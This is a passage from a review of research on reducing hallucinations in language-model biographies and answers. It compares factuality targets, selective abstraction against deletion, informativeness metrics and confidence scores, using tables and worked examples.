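The table shows the percentage of biographies that met each target, for a test set of 183 people.

| Method | At least 80% correct | At least 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
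| Target in the prompt, with training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

Training helped most at the strictest target, though more than three quarters of the biographies still missed it. At the 80% target, the improvement over setting no target amounts to about five people, which could easily be chance.

Users who wanted a biography that was at least 80% correct would have done better to ask for 100%. Only 18.7% of biographies reached 80% when users asked for 80%, whereas 23.6% had no errors when users asked for 100%, so at least that share met the 80% target too. The model has learned to write more cautiously when the target is higher, but the target does not reliably control accuracy.

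Gong and colleagues report that the trained model also gives more information at the same level of factuality. In their introduction, they describe informativeness as the number of verified claims relative to the length of the text, but the definition they give with their metrics counts every claim, true or false. By that definition, an answer with 50 claims, 20 of them true, is twice as informative as one with 25 claims, 22 of them true. Comparing answers with the same factuality avoids this problem, because the answer with more claims also has more true ones.

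### Information the reader did not ask for

Selective abstraction's information measure reflects vagueness, which a count of claims does not, but it also includes false claims. A wrong date of birth counts as much information as the right one, so removing an error lowers coverage just as removing a fact does. Low coverage may therefore mean that a method has deleted many errors, which can be determined only from the risk.

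The measure also does not depend on the question. The title of the novelist's most famous book and her library card number each fit one person, so both score 1. Because the software scores each claim separately, it can also count overlapping information more than once. An answer saying someone was born in London and in England could get 0.39 + 0.28, although the second claim adds no information.

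Goren and colleagues tested whether Wikidata's counts are realistic by having an AI agent with web access estimate the same numbers for 500 claims. Information scores based on the agent's estimates correlated with the originals at 0.75 and differed from them by 0.135 on average. That is more than the difference in score between being born in London and being born in England, so the measure works better for comparing whole answers than single claims. The test also covers only how many entities fit a claim, not whether readers want the claim.

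A rewritten answer can keep much of its information but lose an important fact. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3 30B was asked about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a fundraising campaign for the disease ALS, and wrote that the campaign raised $115 million in eight weeks and a further $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90, the rewritten answer keeps 67% of the information but mentions only the $2.8 million, which now looks like the campaign's total.

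To measure usefulness more directly, the researchers had GPT-5.6 compare 100 rewritten answers with the originals without telling it which was which. The model could search the web and had to consider both correctness and relevant information. It chose the rewritten answer 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the model on 25.

For GPT-5.2, the original answers won 12 comparisons and the rewritten ones won 3, with 5 ties. GPT-5.2 also had the largest relative improvement over deletion, so a better risk-coverage curve did not mean that users should prefer the rewritten answers. The researchers suggest that both versions were often about equally correct, but the original had more detail. For gpt-oss-120b, whose biographies contained many more errors, the rewritten answers won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none. Twenty answers per model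 is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because coarsening helps little when there are few errors to remove.

A high reliability threshold can remove almost all the content from personal advice. In one example, a user asks why a friend has stopped replying after an argument. The original answer is that the friend may be upset, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 90, this becomes "might be experiencing something or be in a particular state".

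### When the confidence score is wrong

Every method in this section depends on a score that ranks doubtful claims below reliable ones. Goren and colleagues compared three such scores on biographies generated by gpt-oss-120b.

| Confidence score | AUROC | Area under the risk-coverage curve (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.74 | 44.30 |
| Average log probability of the tokens | 0.69 | 52.29 |
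| Probability of calling the claim true | 0.35 | 69.42 |

The last score had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The method therefore tended to make true claims less specific before false ones, and risk barely fell as the answers lost information. Gong and colleagues used the same kind of score to choose which claims to delete from their training examples. It may work better for Mistral, but if it does not, they deleted more true claims than necessary.

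Coarsening still beats deletion when the score is weaker. With log probabilities, its area under the curve was 26.8% smaller than deletion's, about the same advantage as with stated confidence. When a true claim gets an undeservedly low score, coarsening removes some of its detail, while deletion removes the whole claim.

Neither method helps with a false claim that has a high score. Qwen3 4B's biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey lists him as the 14th pick in the 2009 draft, but he was the seventh. At a threshold of 99, the rewritten text reduces his birthplace to the United States and keeps only 27.5% of the original information, but it still calls him the 14th pick. The error may also be more convincing after the rewrite, since a reader could take the exact number as a sign of high confidence.

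A stricter threshold can remove such errors only by removing more of everything else. In gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor, about 70% of the claims are unsupported. At a threshold of 75, the rewritten version correctly places his birth in the 1890s but keeps an exact death date that is ten years too late. At 98, the date is gone, and the text ends by describing Cukor as "an older adult" at the end of his life. This version keeps 18% of the original information, and 17% of its claims are still unsupported.
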